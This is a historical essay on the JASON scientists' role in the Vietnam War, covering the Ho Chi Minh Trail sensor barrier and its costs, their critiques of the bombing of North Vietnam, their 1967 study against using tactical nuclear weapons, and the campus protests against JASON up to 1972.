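Destroying trucks mattered only if it reduced the amount of ammunition that arrived. Major General George Keegan, who ran intelligence for the Seventh Air Force in 1968 and 1969, later said that air power could impede no more than "10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics". The Vietnamese army's official history reports a loss of 13.5 per cent of supplies at about the time of the second dry-season campaign, and only 2 per cent in 1971. A victorious army has reasons to play down its losses, but its figure for the early campaigns falls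 within Keegan's range, and he had good reason to want a higher number.

Other estimates are higher. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield, so up to a third might have been lost or used up on the way. Colonel Herman Gilster, a former operations analyst for the Seventh Air Force, argued that the flow through Laos peaked in the 1969–70 dry season and then fell sharply. He suggested that the North might have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down. This is possible, but one would also expect an army preparing a large invasion to build up its stocks first, and the official Vietnamese figures show only a modest drop, from 70,000 tons carried or stored in one year to 60,000 in the next.

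Those tonnages come to between 160 and 190 tons a day. In 1966 the Jasons had designed their barrier to deal with 180 tons a day. After several years of sensors and heavy bombing, the North Vietnamese were moving about as much as the scientists had assumed before anyone built the system.

The North Vietnamese used many of the countermeasures that the Jasons had listed, along with some new ones. They destroyed sensors when they found them, drove animals past them, played recordings of truck engines and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the devices that detected human scent. They learned to recognize aircraft dropping sensors, which dived less steeply than those dropping bombs and released objects that fell more slowly. They also noticed that American ground crews changed shifts in the late afternoon. Convoys ran then, because the day fighters had left and the gunships, which needed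 darkness, had not arrived.

Road-building was probably more important than any of these tricks. At the height of the bombing, the North Vietnamese were adding one or two miles of road a day, much of it under trees they tied together and decorated with potted plants. They also floated drums of fuel down rivers and laid a fuel pipeline from the North. The network may have reached 12,000 miles of roads and paths, but sensors could detect traffic only on roads the Americans already knew about.

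The scientists had considered anti-aircraft guns the most serious countermeasure, and the number defending the trail rose from about 600 in the first dry season to 1,500 in the third. In early 1972, missiles drove the AC-130 gunship, the Air Force's best truck-hunting aircraft, away from the busiest roads.

That March, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail without any sensor detecting them. General Lucius Clay, the Air Force's commander in the Pacific, asked how his service had missed so much. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that the sensors had worked but had covered only the roads the Americans had found. Covering the rest would have required "many, many, more sensors" and far more reconnaissance over well-defended country. According to Nalty, Sturdevant concluded that this would have been too expensive and that too many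 lives would have been lost.

Hanoi also usually decided when to fight in the South, and sensors could not change that. When supplies ran short, its troops could avoid battle until more arrived. In a short paper for the 1966 summer study, Deitchman had argued that the United States could not win a war of attrition because the other side started most of the fighting and could therefore control its own losses. Attacks on the North's supply lines had a large effect only during the invasion of 1972, when Hanoi committed itself to months of continuous battle. By then the aircraft were mostly bombing the ports, railways and roads of North Vietnam.

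Thayer's summary seems fair. He thought the air strikes "probably did impose a ceiling" on the fighting in the South, but a high one, because the communist forces needed so few supplies. Deitchman later went further, arguing that the system, though not totally successful, significantly affected the course of the war. That is true of Khe Sanh and perhaps of the timing of some offensives, but an effect on the outcome is hard to see, since Hanoi kept fighting and won in 1975.

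The system was also very expensive. Nalty gives $1.68 billion for sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment, $450 million for laser-guided bombs and modified aircraft, and about $200 million a year to keep it running. Other accounts put the running cost at $1 billion a year, probably because they include the air strikes, which cost about $18 million a week. The total from November 1968 to March 1972 was roughly $6 billion, or about $130,000 per truck by the Air Force's count and $500,000 by the CIA's. These figures overstate the cost per truck, because the aircraft also hit depots, guns and roads. But North Vietnam's allies supplied the replacements, so Hanoi did not have to pay for most of what the Americans destroyed.

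### Where the bombs went

Several of the scientists had wanted the barrier to take the place of bombing the North. While the military was building it, the bombing of the North increased. McNamara's memo of October 1966 had already recorded a rise from 4,000 to 12,000 attack sorties a month. The bombs dropped on the North went from 63,000 tons in 1965 to 136,000 in 1966 and 226,000 in 1967. Laos followed a different course:

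| Period | Attack sorties over North Vietnam | Sorties over southern Laos |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 25,000 in the year | About 500 a month |
| 1966 | 79,000 in the year | About 5,000 a month by summer |
| 1967 | 108,000 in the year | Heavy bombing continued; about 103,000 over all of Laos since December 1964 |
| 1968 | Southern part only from April; none after 1 November | 4,700 in October, 12,800 in November |
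| 1969–71 | Occasional strikes | About 11,500 a month in the 1970–71 dry season |
| November 1971 – March 1972 | Occasional strikes | About 6,500 a month |
| April 1972 – early 1973 | Heavy bombing for most of the period, until January 1973 | Fewer, as aircraft moved to other targets; bombing ended in 1973 |

The monthly rates for Laos in the last two dry seasons come from campaign totals and daily averages, and are less exact than the annual figures for the North. But there was clearly a change in November 1968, when sorties over southern Laos nearly tripled as soon as Johnson stopped bombing the North.

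In Nalty's account, the barrier played almost no part in Johnson's decision to limit and then end the bombing of North Vietnam. In March 1968 the President was dealing with the shock of the Tet offensive, a leaked request for 206,000 more troops and a humiliating result in the New Hampshire primary. His senior advisers wanted a negotiated settlement. On 31 March he limited the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam to encourage talks, and on 1 November he ended it. The result still looks a little like what the scientists had wanted. Nalty even writes that attacks on the trail, "as envisioned by the Jason Summer Study", took over from the bombing of the North as the shield for American withdrawal.

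The sensors had given Johnson little reason for confidence by the time of his speech in March 1968. The system aimed at trucks had been running for only four months, and pilots confirmed only about 5 per cent of its reports in March, largely because of bad weather. The argument for replacing the bombing with the barrier required the barrier to work first. Instead, the bombing of North Vietnam stopped in November, two weeks before the main campaign over Laos began.

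Johnson would very probably have stopped bombing the North in 1968 even if the Jasons had never met. The sensor system may have made the halt a little easier to defend, because officials could tell critics that the United States was still attacking the supplies, and with new technology. But the United States could have attacked the trail more heavily without any sensors. It had flown regular strikes there since April 1965, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* recounts, and after the halt it had hundreds of spare aircraft.

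The bombing halt also ended with the invasion of 1972, when President Nixon resumed bombing North Vietnam and mined its harbours, which the Joint Chiefs had wanted to do since 1966. Nalty compares Rolling Thunder with Commando Hunt and concludes that one did "as well, or as poorly, as the other" at making Hanoi back down.

### Who was killed

American airmen were safer over Laos than over North Vietnam. The Air Force lost 541 aircraft in Rolling Thunder and fewer than a third as many in the four dry-season campaigns over the trail. But those campaigns lasted only about 23 months in total, against 44 for Rolling Thunder, so the monthly loss rate was a little over half as high. That difference still saved many men from death or from prison in Hanoi.

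In May 1967 McNamara told Johnson that the bombing of the North might be killing or seriously injuring 1,000 non-combatants a week. One official American estimate put civilian deaths from the whole of Rolling Thunder at about 52,000, or nearly 1,200 a month. If the bombing had continued at that rate from November 1968 until the spring of 1972, it would have killed almost 50,000 more. This is only a rough guide, since the targets and defences would have changed, but it suggests that the halt saved tens of thousands of lives in North Vietnam. The barrier probably did very little to bring about the halt, so it deserves little credit for saving them.

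Nobody made a comparable count in Laos. The American ambassador in Vientiane had to approve the position of every string of sensors, partly to keep strikes away from civilians, and officials assumed that people loyal to the Laotian government had left the area around the trail. But between 40,000 and 50,000 people worked on the trail at any one time, including many conscripted Laotians, whom the sensors could not distinguish from soldiers. Secrecy also hid the damage from the American public. The American government did not acknowledge its part in the war in Laos until March 1970, and it told the families of airmen lost there only that they had gone missing in "Southeast Asia".

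American bombs dropped on Laos during the war are still killing people. Between 1964 and 1973, American aircraft dropped at least two million tons of bombs on the country, about twice as much as on North Vietnam. These included more than 270 million cluster bomblets, each about the size of a tennis ball, and perhaps 80 million of them failed to explode. Laos's national survey, completed in 2008, found that unexploded munitions and mines had killed or injured about 50,000 people since 1964, some 20,000 of them after the war. Many were children who had picked up a bomblet to play with.

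The toll has since fallen from about 300 people a year in 2008 to a few dozen a year in the early 2020s. By then surveyors had confirmed more than 1,500 square kilometres of dangerous land and were still searching. Teams were clearing roughly 50 square kilometres a year, so clearing even the land already identified would take about 30 years.

Most of this harm was unrelated to the barrier. Van Staaveren's *Interdiction in Southern Laos, 1960-1968* (1993) describes two air wars, one against the trail in the south and one in support of the Laotian government in the north. The sensors were not used in the northern war, which left some of the worst contamination in the country, around the Plain of Jars. The United States had also been bombing the south for three years when it installed the first sensors.

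That leaves the bombing of southern Laos from December 1967 onwards. The rate in October 1968, before the halt in the bombing of North Vietnam, was already more than a third of the November rate, so at least that much bombing would probably have continued without the barrier. Most of the increase came from aircraft that the halt had freed. Monteagle Stearns, the deputy head of the American embassy in Vientiane, told senators in 1969 that the planes were available and could not be left with nothing to do. In the last dry season, AC-130 gunships, which found most of their targets with their own instruments, accounted for about 7,300 of the 10,700 trucks the Air Force claimed.

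The barrier's share of the deaths in Laos was therefore probably small, but nobody can reliably estimate it. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the published figures do not show how many trucks the Air Force hit because of the sensors, or how many bombs it dropped in response to their reports. Nalty says that the surveillance network made the Commando Hunt campaigns possible. That seems too strong for the bombing as a whole, since the Air Force had bombed the trail for years without the network. It is fairer for the strikes at night and in bad weather, when pilots could see nothing.

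The sensors also influenced the choice of weapon. They showed only roughly where a convoy was, so the Air Force used bombs that covered a wide area. Brigadier General William Evans, who oversaw the service's use of sensors, explained in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets". Many of these strikes used cluster bombs, which leave the most dangerous unexploded munitions. In this respect, the system probably made the aftermath worse than the same number of sorties would have without it.

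The Jasons had made the same choice in 1966, when they asked for 10,000 cluster bombs a month. If each held about 600 bomblets, as the most common type did, the barrier would have required some 72 million bomblets a year. Over four years, that would have roughly equalled the number the United States dropped on Laos in the entire war. The scientists expected the North Vietnamese to give up long before then. But even if the barrier had been built exactly as they designed it and had replaced the bombing of the North, it could still have left southern Laos full of unexploded bomblets.

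### After the war

The South Vietnamese did not take over the network, and the Americans shipped the computers home from Thailand. American troops in South Vietnam had already used the sensor technology to protect their bases and catch people laying mines on roads, and the US Border Patrol was testing it by about 1970. Deitchman saw the system as an early version of the way American forces now link sensors, computers and aircraft.

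Gatlin asked in his July 1968 report whether the equipment might be used to monitor truce lines. From 1976, American civilians used ground sensors this way in the Sinai desert, watching two mountain passes between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. There was no jungle to hide a road, and both governments had agreed to let the Americans be there.

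## Did the scientists' criticism have more effect than their design?

The scientists' criticism of the bombing probably did more to restrain the war than their barrier did, although its effect was small. The barrier became an expensive programme that did not replace any bombing. The 1966 assessment of Rolling Thunder, which proposed no new equipment, helped McNamara persuade Johnson to stop raising the number of attacks on North Vietnam. Many of the same scientists wrote a harsher assessment in 1967, and four Jasons separately argued against using nuclear weapons in the war. The effect of each study depended on whether officials read it, believed it and acted on it.

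### The case against Rolling Thunder

The team that studied the bombing finished its report in late August 1966. The team relied mainly on intelligence the government already had, and its members were surprised by how much the agencies agreed. In a summary that McNamara attached to his October memo to Johnson, the team called its findings "merely sharpened conclusions" of existing intelligence reports.

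*The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of the Pentagon Papers, quotes the report at length. The scientists wrote that by July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to fight in the South at the current level. Their reasons were mostly economic. North Vietnam was a country of subsistence farmers with little industry to destroy. Most of the weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and North Vietnam only passed them on. The forces in the South needed so little from outside that a small part of the transport network could carry it. The bombing had done about $86 million of damage by mid-July, while Hanoi's allies had sent between $250 million and $400 million in aid in 1965 alone.

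The scientists also looked at that summer's main escalation, a campaign against petroleum stores that began on 29 June on McNamara's recommendation. Trucks in Laos used less than 5 per cent of North Vietnam's petroleum, so even a real shortage might not have stopped them.

The Joint Chiefs could accept all of this and still blame the restrictions on the bombing, so the scientists considered the heavier campaign the Chiefs wanted, including mines in Haiphong harbour. They thought it would make supplies more expensive to move but would probably not seriously reduce them. They also criticised military planners for assuming that enough damage would eventually make Hanoi give up. Analysts counted the damage in the North and assessed the fighting in the South separately, and nobody had worked out how one affected the other. The scientists saw "no firm basis" for deciding whether any feasible amount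 of bombing would achieve American aims.

Morale was further from the scientists' own field. They wrote that historical and social research had shown that a direct attack tends to strengthen a society's support for its government. Their evidence from North Vietnam was more mixed. The raids had aroused patriotism but also caused hardship, especially when the government evacuated the cities and split up families.

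In November 1966 the Joint Chiefs made a better objection than the one about restrictions. They argued that infiltration during the bombing should be compared with what it would have been without any bombing. Infiltration had risen during the campaign, but it might otherwise have risen faster. The scientists could not measure how much infiltration there would have been without the bombing, but their point about spare capacity answers much of the objection. If Hanoi needed only a small fraction of its roads and railways to supply the war, damage to them was probably not what limited how much it sent.

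### How far McNamara believed it

The Pentagon's historians thought that the summer study's conclusions and recommendations had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. They reasoned that the scientists were eminent and had not joined the public criticism of the war, that their reports were blunt, and that the reports arrived when McNamara already had doubts. This is plausible, but the historians had to infer it from what McNamara did next. One of the main signs they relied on was his quick adoption of the barrier, but that is better evidence of his interest in the design than of his belief in the criticism. He had also asked for a barrier study before the scientists began work.

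The October memo is stronger evidence. McNamara attached the team's five main conclusions, so the criticism went to the President within seven weeks. But he put extracts from CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency reports before them, and these contained nearly the same criticism.

McNamara had also just watched the petroleum campaign fail. In July he told Admiral Sharp that Johnson wanted the complete "strangulation" of North Vietnam's petroleum system. By the end of the month aircraft had destroyed 70 per cent of the country's large storage tanks, but no shortage followed. Tankers unloaded into barges offshore, and the North Vietnamese hid fuel in drums around the country. McNamara complained to the Air Force and the Navy about the gap between their forecasts and the results. He would probably have turned against further escalation that autumn even without the scientists.

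The scientists went further than the intelligence agencies mainly in their predictions. George Carver, a CIA official who reviewed the October memo for the agency's director, agreed that the bombing had not worked and should stay at its current level. But he thought that closing Haiphong and continuously cutting the railways to China could have a significant impact. In January 1967, according to the second volume of the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*, CIA analysts compared several possible campaigns and judged an unlimited one the most promising. That same month, McNamara told two Senate committees that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow to the South. This view was closer to the scientists' than to the CIA's, and is the best sign that he believed them.

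McNamara did not accept all of the scientists' criticism. In a draft memo to Johnson in November 1966, he called a substantial air campaign against the supply routes "clearly necessary and worthwhile" and wrote that it limited the force Hanoi could support in the South. The scientists had accepted that some limit might exist, but they had found no basis for saying where it lay or that Hanoi was anywhere near it. McNamara objected to the campaign's cost, which was at least $250 million a month, when all the damage it had done since February 1965 came to about $140 million.

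McNaughton's complaint that the study had not shown whether he had a winning strategy is harder to interpret. Deitchman took it as a refusal to learn. But McNaughton was bothered by the uncertainty of the figures on enemy casualties and infiltration, and the scientists had themselves concluded that nobody could tell how much force would be enough. He was therefore complaining about one of their findings. He also didn't need them to convince him about the bombing. Early that year he had sent McNamara the paper proposing a barrier, which argued that future bombing could not be expected to keep Hanoi's support for its forces in the South below what they needed. In 1967 he backed McNamara's efforts to limit the bombing. He may have wanted the scientists to tell him what would work.

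Few other people could have been persuaded, because only General Wheeler and Walt Rostow received copies of the summer's reports outside McNamara's department. Colonel Ginsburgh, who had been very sceptical about the barrier, sent Rostow a critique of the five conclusions on 13 September, so the White House staff had the counter-arguments a month before McNamara presented the conclusions to Johnson.

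### A ceiling on the number of attacks

On 11 November 1966, three days after the congressional elections, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the air war over the North would stay at its current level. Sharp had asked for ten more fighter squadrons to fly more than 12,000 attack sorties a month. McNamara refused on the weak grounds that nobody had approved any new squadrons.

This decision was in line with the scientists' report, but they were not the only people pushing for it. McNamara's Systems Analysis office, which compared the costs and results of military programmes, had calculated that Sharp's plan would lose 230 aircraft in 1967 and cost $1.1 billion while doing negligible damage. The Pentagon Papers note how closely the office's reasoning resembled the scientists', but the analysts could have reached it independently from the same intelligence.

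The ceiling also restrained the bombing less than it appeared to. Attacks on the North averaged about 9,000 a month in 1967, well below the limit, but the tonnage of bombs rose by about two thirds over 1966. Johnson kept approving new targets. In February 1967 he allowed the mining of rivers and an attack on the country's main steelworks, and in April aircraft bombed the power stations in Haiphong and two airfields for the first time. The scientists had written that this kind of expansion would achieve little.

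The scientists' design had a much faster effect than their criticism. McNamara appointed a general to build the barrier 16 days after the scientists briefed him, and the general soon had more money than he could easily spend. McNamara took six weeks to recommend a limit on the bombing, and two more years passed before the bombing stopped. This was partly because McNamara could start a weapons programme on his own authority, while only Johnson could change the bombing. The criticism had a slower and weaker effect, but it at least moved policy in the direction the scientists wanted.

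### The second assessment, December 1967

By the summer of 1967 McNamara was under attack for restraining the bombing. Senator John Stennis and his colleagues on the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee complained in *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) that civilian controls had "shackled the true potential of airpower". The Pentagon Papers cover these weeks under the heading "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation".

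On 25 August, six days before the senators reported, McNamara restated the bombing's three aims: to reduce infiltration or make it require more resources, to raise morale in South Vietnam, and to punish Hanoi for as long as it continued the war. Many of the scientists from 1966 were then preparing the new study he had asked for, and they judged the campaign by these aims.

The scientists dropped the previous year's qualifications about infiltration and said that the bombing had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to mount and support operations in the South. More than 86,000 men had gone south in 1966 despite the bombing. Damage in the North now exceeded $370 million, but Hanoi's allies had sent nearly $600 million in economic aid and another $1 billion in military aid, so North Vietnam was a stronger military power than before the bombing. Between 300,000 and 600,000 people had left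 their normal work, many of them part-time, to repair the damage and cope with the raids, but the scientists thought that most had been underemployed on farms. They concluded that the amount reaching the South reflected Hanoi's intentions rather than its capabilities.

South Vietnamese morale had risen with each escalation, then fallen back as the new attacks became routine. The scientists saw no sign that the harm these attacks caused had weakened the North Vietnamese leadership's determination. North Vietnam was still sending thousands of young people abroad for higher education and technical training, which the scientists took as evidence that its leaders expected to win.

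The scientists also examined nine other ways of using American air power, including mining the ports and bombing the dikes, and reported that they were "unable to devise a bombing campaign in the North" that would reduce the flow of men. This was more useful to McNamara than another list of failures, because critics of the restrictions on the bombing could always answer such a list by saying that nobody had tried the right targets.

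The Pentagon's historians judged that the study was probably the most categorical rejection of the bombing by any official or semi-official group. But its reception was almost an anticlimax. The scientists submitted it in mid-December, about two weeks after Johnson had announced that McNamara would leave. Paul Warnke, who had succeeded McNaughton after his death in an air crash that July, asked them to rework some passages he thought illogical. Warnke sent the final version to McNamara on 3 January 1968, with copies to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, the Joint Chiefs and Sharp.

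McNamara did not need persuading by then, and the historians say the study confirmed what he had been arguing for a year. It was unlikely to persuade the Joint Chiefs, who had told him again in mid-December that the bombing was effective and that he should not endorse a halt.

The disagreement outlasted both studies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study by Robert Biles, describes an early 1969 review of the war in which every agency gave its opinion. The Joint Chiefs and the command in Saigon thought the air attacks on the supply routes had succeeded, while the CIA, the State Department and the civilians in the Pentagon thought they had failed. Both the Chiefs and the CIA accepted that the bombing destroyed between 20 and 35 per cent of the supplies moving through Laos, but the Chiefs held that Hanoi could not replace what it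 lost. The CIA replied that the forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day, so Hanoi could send a little more. The scientists had made the same argument in 1966, and its opponents then had not changed their minds by 1969.

Other officials agreed with the scientists about infiltration and still wanted to bomb. Rostow wrote in 1967 that he and his colleagues had never expected the bombing to stop infiltration. They hoped the harm it did might affect when Hanoi decided to end the war. The scientists had found no evidence for that hope either, but could not rule it out. Biles concludes that the bombing harmed North Vietnam heavily, but that this served no purpose unless it changed what Hanoi did.

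The case that the second assessment changed a decision depends on Johnson's partial bombing halt of March 1968. The Pentagon Papers conclude that the study, along with two others, laid "the analytical groundwork" for the halt. The other two were a CIA report, which reached similar conclusions about the bombing, and SEACABIN, in which Pentagon civilians and Joint Staff officers considered what would happen if the bombing stopped. SEACABIN was more cautious than the scientists' study and found the evidence too uncertain to show whether the bombing limited Hanoi's war effort. Warnke concluded from SEACABIN and the scientists' study together that even a long pause would not add much to the enemy's strength in the South.

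That conclusion was useful a few weeks later, when the Tet offensive led Johnson's advisers to seek talks. It countered the most obvious objection to a bombing halt, that it would cost American lives. But Johnson had urgent political reasons to cut the bombing, and the historians do not show that he read the scientists' study. The study probably made the decision easier for people who already favoured it.

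### The case against nuclear weapons

The nuclear study began with a remark Freeman Dyson overheard in the spring of 1966. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, a senior Pentagon official with access to Johnson said that the United States might do well to "toss in a nuke" now and then, so the enemy could never be sure what was coming. Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright were appalled and decided to work out what would happen if the United States did so.

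Deitchman remembers similar talk among military planners, who thought that "a few nukes" might close the Mu Gia pass for good. He supposes that McNamara or McNaughton may have asked for the study. Both accounts can be right, since the four men could have proposed the subject and McNamara could have welcomed it.

Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) expected moral arguments to have little effect, so they tried to keep *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* within "technical military analysis". They assumed that the United States would use nuclear weapons only on military targets in the theatre of war and would avoid killing civilians as far as practicable. They spent three man-months on the work and called almost all of their conclusions tentative.

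The scientists first considered what nuclear weapons could do for the United States. Bridges, airfields and missile sites were good targets, but soldiers were not, because they moved in small groups under trees and the Americans could seldom find them. In one exercise, the crew of a two-seat observation aircraft made eight flights over an area full of military targets without spotting any. Cluster bombs were more cost-effective than nuclear weapons against troops in the open. Replacing Rolling Thunder entirely with nuclear attacks would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

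The mountain passes were the most tempting target because a few hundred large weapons could knock down enough forest to block all the roads and trails into Laos. The scientists expected 50,000 men to reopen a substantial part of the network within a month or two. They roughly guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail in a day, which meant that together the men could clear nearly 95 miles a day. Repeat attacks would be less effective, because "a tree can only be blown down once" and the fallen trunks would shelter people from the next explosion. Fallout would not keep people out for long either, unless the Americans were willing to endanger civilians up to 200 miles away.

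The scientists then considered what would happen if the guerrillas used nuclear weapons against American forces. Those forces were crowded into 14 main bases in South Vietnam, which contained about 70 target areas roughly two miles across. If the Soviet Union gave the guerrillas about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, each a little less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and they hit every area in one coordinated attack, American fighting strength in the country would be "essentially annihilated". A few weapons used now and then would still cause very heavy casualties. The scientists described how guerrillas might drive a bomb into a helicopter base in a stolen truck, or tow one into Da Nang harbour behind an underwater sled.

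So the United States offered the better targets for nuclear weapons. Using them would also teach guerrillas elsewhere what such a weapon could do to a large base or a canal. Dyson and colleagues mentioned Panama, Venezuela, the Middle East and South Africa. They expected the political effects to be "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic. In 2003 Dyson still thought the imbalance in targets was the main conclusion, and he told an interviewer quoted by Dawn that it applied even more to the fight against terrorism.

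Much of this depends on whether the Soviet Union would have supplied the weapons, which the scientists admitted they could not predict. Moscow might have been too afraid of a general war to respond. But their argument holds even without a Soviet response, because they had also found that nuclear weapons would not win the war even if only the United States used them.

### Did anyone act on the nuclear study?

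IDA published the study in March 1967, and it stayed secret until the Nautilus Institute, a research group, released it in March 2003. *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* (Kucia) reported the release, and the Senate's proceedings for the next day include a detailed account of the findings (Congressional Record, 2003). Nobody can show that Johnson's officials gave the study that much attention.

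Shortly before the release, Peter Hayes, the institute's director, asked people who had been involved what had become of the study. Deitchman thought it had worked. He had often heard talk of nuclear weapons during his earlier time at the Pentagon but heard none after he returned in the autumn of 1966. He inferred that McNamara had put a stop to it, or that people had dropped the subject because McNamara refused to consider it. But Deitchman had returned to a different job, so he may have been talking to different people. He believed McNamara knew the results, yet he could not remember anyone discussing them with him, either at the Pentagon or on Cape Cod.

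Harold Brown, who had run Pentagon research before becoming Secretary of the Air Force, was sure that nobody had briefed him on the study, even though his service would have dropped many of the weapons. He said he agreed with the extracts Hayes showed him and believed he would have agreed at the time. Harold Lewis, who chaired JASON when the four men did the study, said it had been no big deal.

Brown's answer suggests why the study may have changed so little. The four scientists had written that most military experts and most of the public already thought nuclear weapons would bring no advantage that outweighed the political damage. They gave careful reasons for an opinion that McNamara and Brown very probably held anyway.

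The planning did not stop either. On 1 February 1968, during the siege of Khe Sanh, General Wheeler asked Admiral Sharp to have his planners look at nuclear options in case the base was about to fall. According to Hayes, one reason was that the administration might face criticism if it lost the base without having studied them. 19FortyFive reports that the operation was called Fracture Jaw and that Johnson cancelled it as soon as he found out.

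The scientists' technical argument was also at its weakest in a battle like Khe Sanh. They had written that nuclear weapons could stop an enemy who massed his troops, and the North Vietnamese were massing theirs around a known position. The scientists' warnings about vulnerable American bases and political damage still applied. But Johnson had feared a wider war with China and the Soviet Union long before the Jasons wrote their study, and that fear would have been reason enough to cancel the plan.

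## Why did campuses turn against the Jasons, and what did the protests change?

Protesters first targeted the universities that belonged to IDA, and targeted individual Jasons only after leaked documents showed what the Jasons had worked on. By 1972 demonstrators were stopping the Jasons' physics lectures in Europe and picketing their homes in New York. The protests helped end the universities' formal ties to IDA and made advising the Pentagon much less respectable, but JASON found a new host and kept its Pentagon funding.

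### From IDA to the Jasons

Students at Princeton held the first protests against IDA in 1967, according to Brown and colleagues. Princeton was one of IDA's dozen member universities, and IDA had a communications research centre there. Few people outside the government had heard of JASON, so the students objected mainly to their university helping to run a military research organisation.

IDA expected questions about JASON too. Bridger found that in November 1967 IDA told the Jasons to refer anyone who asked about the connection to its secretary, James Cross. It assured them that their universities had no right to interfere with their consulting, and that keeping secret papers in a campus office was no different from "locking one's desk". Two months later, Gell-Mann learned that two journalists had been asking about the Dana Hall study and knew who belonged to JASON.

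At Columbia the issue was part of a larger revolt. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical student organisation, demanded that the university leave IDA. Columbia's president, Grayson Kirk, was an IDA trustee, and Literary Hub's *Inside the Occupation of Columbia’s Hamilton Hall, 1968 Version* explains that this made it easy for students to direct their anger about the war at the university. Six SDS members faced discipline for one protest against IDA, according to Bryn Mawr College. On 23 April 1968, SDS and the Students' Afro-American Society began occupying buildings. They wanted Columbia to cut its ties to war research and to stop building a gymnasium in a Harlem park. Nearly a week later, police cleared the buildings and arrested more than 700 people, according to Zinn Education Project's *April 23, 1968*.

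Columbia then gave up its membership, and IDA reorganised so that individuals rather than universities made up its governing body. This was a victory for the students, but it hardly affected the Jasons, who worked for IDA as private consultants and could continue whether or not their universities belonged to it.

In 1970 an antiwar group, the Student Mobilization Committee, published secret minutes of a 1967 JASON seminar on counterinsurgency in Thailand, and another organisation published a list of 43 members. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) is therefore a little late in dating scientists' first knowledge of JASON, among those worried about the war, to 1971. In the minutes, Gell-Mann asked whether researchers could find out how "increasing police density or ear cutting, or other negatives" affected villagers' attitudes. The minutes are only notes, and do not show whether he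 was proposing such measures or asking about things already being done. Either way, he had mentioned mutilation as a possible subject for social science, and protesters quoted the remark for years.

The barrier study became public in June 1971, when newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers. The secret history named JASON, described how McNamara had taken up the design, and quoted its monthly requirements, including 20 million mines and 10,000 cluster bombs. It also quoted the scientists' case against bombing North Vietnam, but protesters gave this much less attention than the list of munitions, which they printed on their leaflets. The list alone shocked many physicists, who now knew that some of the most admired people in their field had worked out how many cluster bombs to drop on Laos.

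### The confrontations of 1972

The largest protests against JASON came nearly a year later, after North Vietnam's spring invasion had led Nixon to resume heavy bombing. Five Columbia physicists were on the membership lists: Garwin, Lederman, Henry Foley, Malvin Ruderman and Norman Christ. From March, members of the radical group Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA) picketed Pupin Hall, the physics building, every Wednesday. On 24 April they occupied it with students and with professors from some twenty colleges.

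Brown and colleagues call the four-day occupation a non-violent act of civil disobedience, but do not say how it ended. UPI's *Students Evict Protesters* (1972) reports that on the Friday about 40 students forced their way in and scuffled with about 50 protesters. A spokesman for the campus strike said the protesters left after taking some files on war research.

The campaign then moved to the professors' homes. Physics Today reported that October that demonstrators had picketed Ruderman's apartment house in June and held a 24-hour vigil at Foley's in August. Foley received abusive letters and believed the protesters wanted to make the Jasons resign. Elsewhere, somebody burned down Gordon MacDonald's garage, although he had helped to write reports against the bombing.

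Accounts of Gell-Mann's visit to Paris in June disagree about what happened and when. He had come to lecture on quarks at the Collège de France. According to *Le Monde*'s report, which Weinrub (1972) reprints in translation in *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation*, he arrived at five o'clock on Tuesday 13 June. Members of an antiwar collective from the physics laboratories at Orsay read out a leaflet and asked him about the bombing of dikes and his work for JASON. He said that he had not come to speak about Indochina, left the hall at 5.19, and spoke to a much smaller audience in another room. According to *Physics Today*, the demonstrators returned the next day, and this time administrators escorted him to the street. The collective claimed to have thrown him out itself, but one of its leaflets dates the expulsion to 13 June and its poster to 14 June. Most likely he gave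 a shortened or relocated lecture on the Tuesday and none on the Wednesday.

Drell also faced demonstrators that summer, at the University of Rome in early July. He refused to denounce American policy but spent ten minutes talking about JASON and government advice. The demonstrators left and he began his lecture. About fifteen minutes later a larger group arrived with a bullhorn, and he picked up his papers and left.

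Drell was due to start teaching at a summer school in Cargèse, Corsica, on 24 July. Twenty of the thirty students had signed a protest against American scientists' work for JASON, and some had written on the blackboards that he could not speak about "pure" physics until he had denounced it. Drell offered to discuss JASON at any time after his first lecture, but the students wanted the discussion beforehand. When he asked those who wanted the lecture to stand, about five did. The director gave the students until noon the next day to find a solution, and when they could not, he closed the school a week early. The students called his decision "authoritarian". The director and Drell thought that making a man answer political questions before he could teach violated academic freedom.

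In August almost all of the sixty or so participants in a school on the history of physics at Varenna, in northern Italy, signed a statement condemning scientists who had willingly taken part in the war. The signatories included the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies. Supporters then took the statement to a physics conference at Batavia, Illinois, where only 21 of more than 700 people signed it. Most of the 21 were Europeans.

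Weinrub suggests that the Americans feared the Jasons' influence, advised the government themselves, or used political innocence as an excuse. Support for the war was probably not the main reason for their silence. A survey covered in the same issue of Physics Today found that about two thirds of ordinary physics faculty opposed the administration's Vietnam policy, as did 81 per cent of the most productive faculty at leading universities. Only 31 per cent of physics faculty approved of secret weapons research on campus. Many evidently disliked both the war and the secrecy but would not publicly condemn colleagues.

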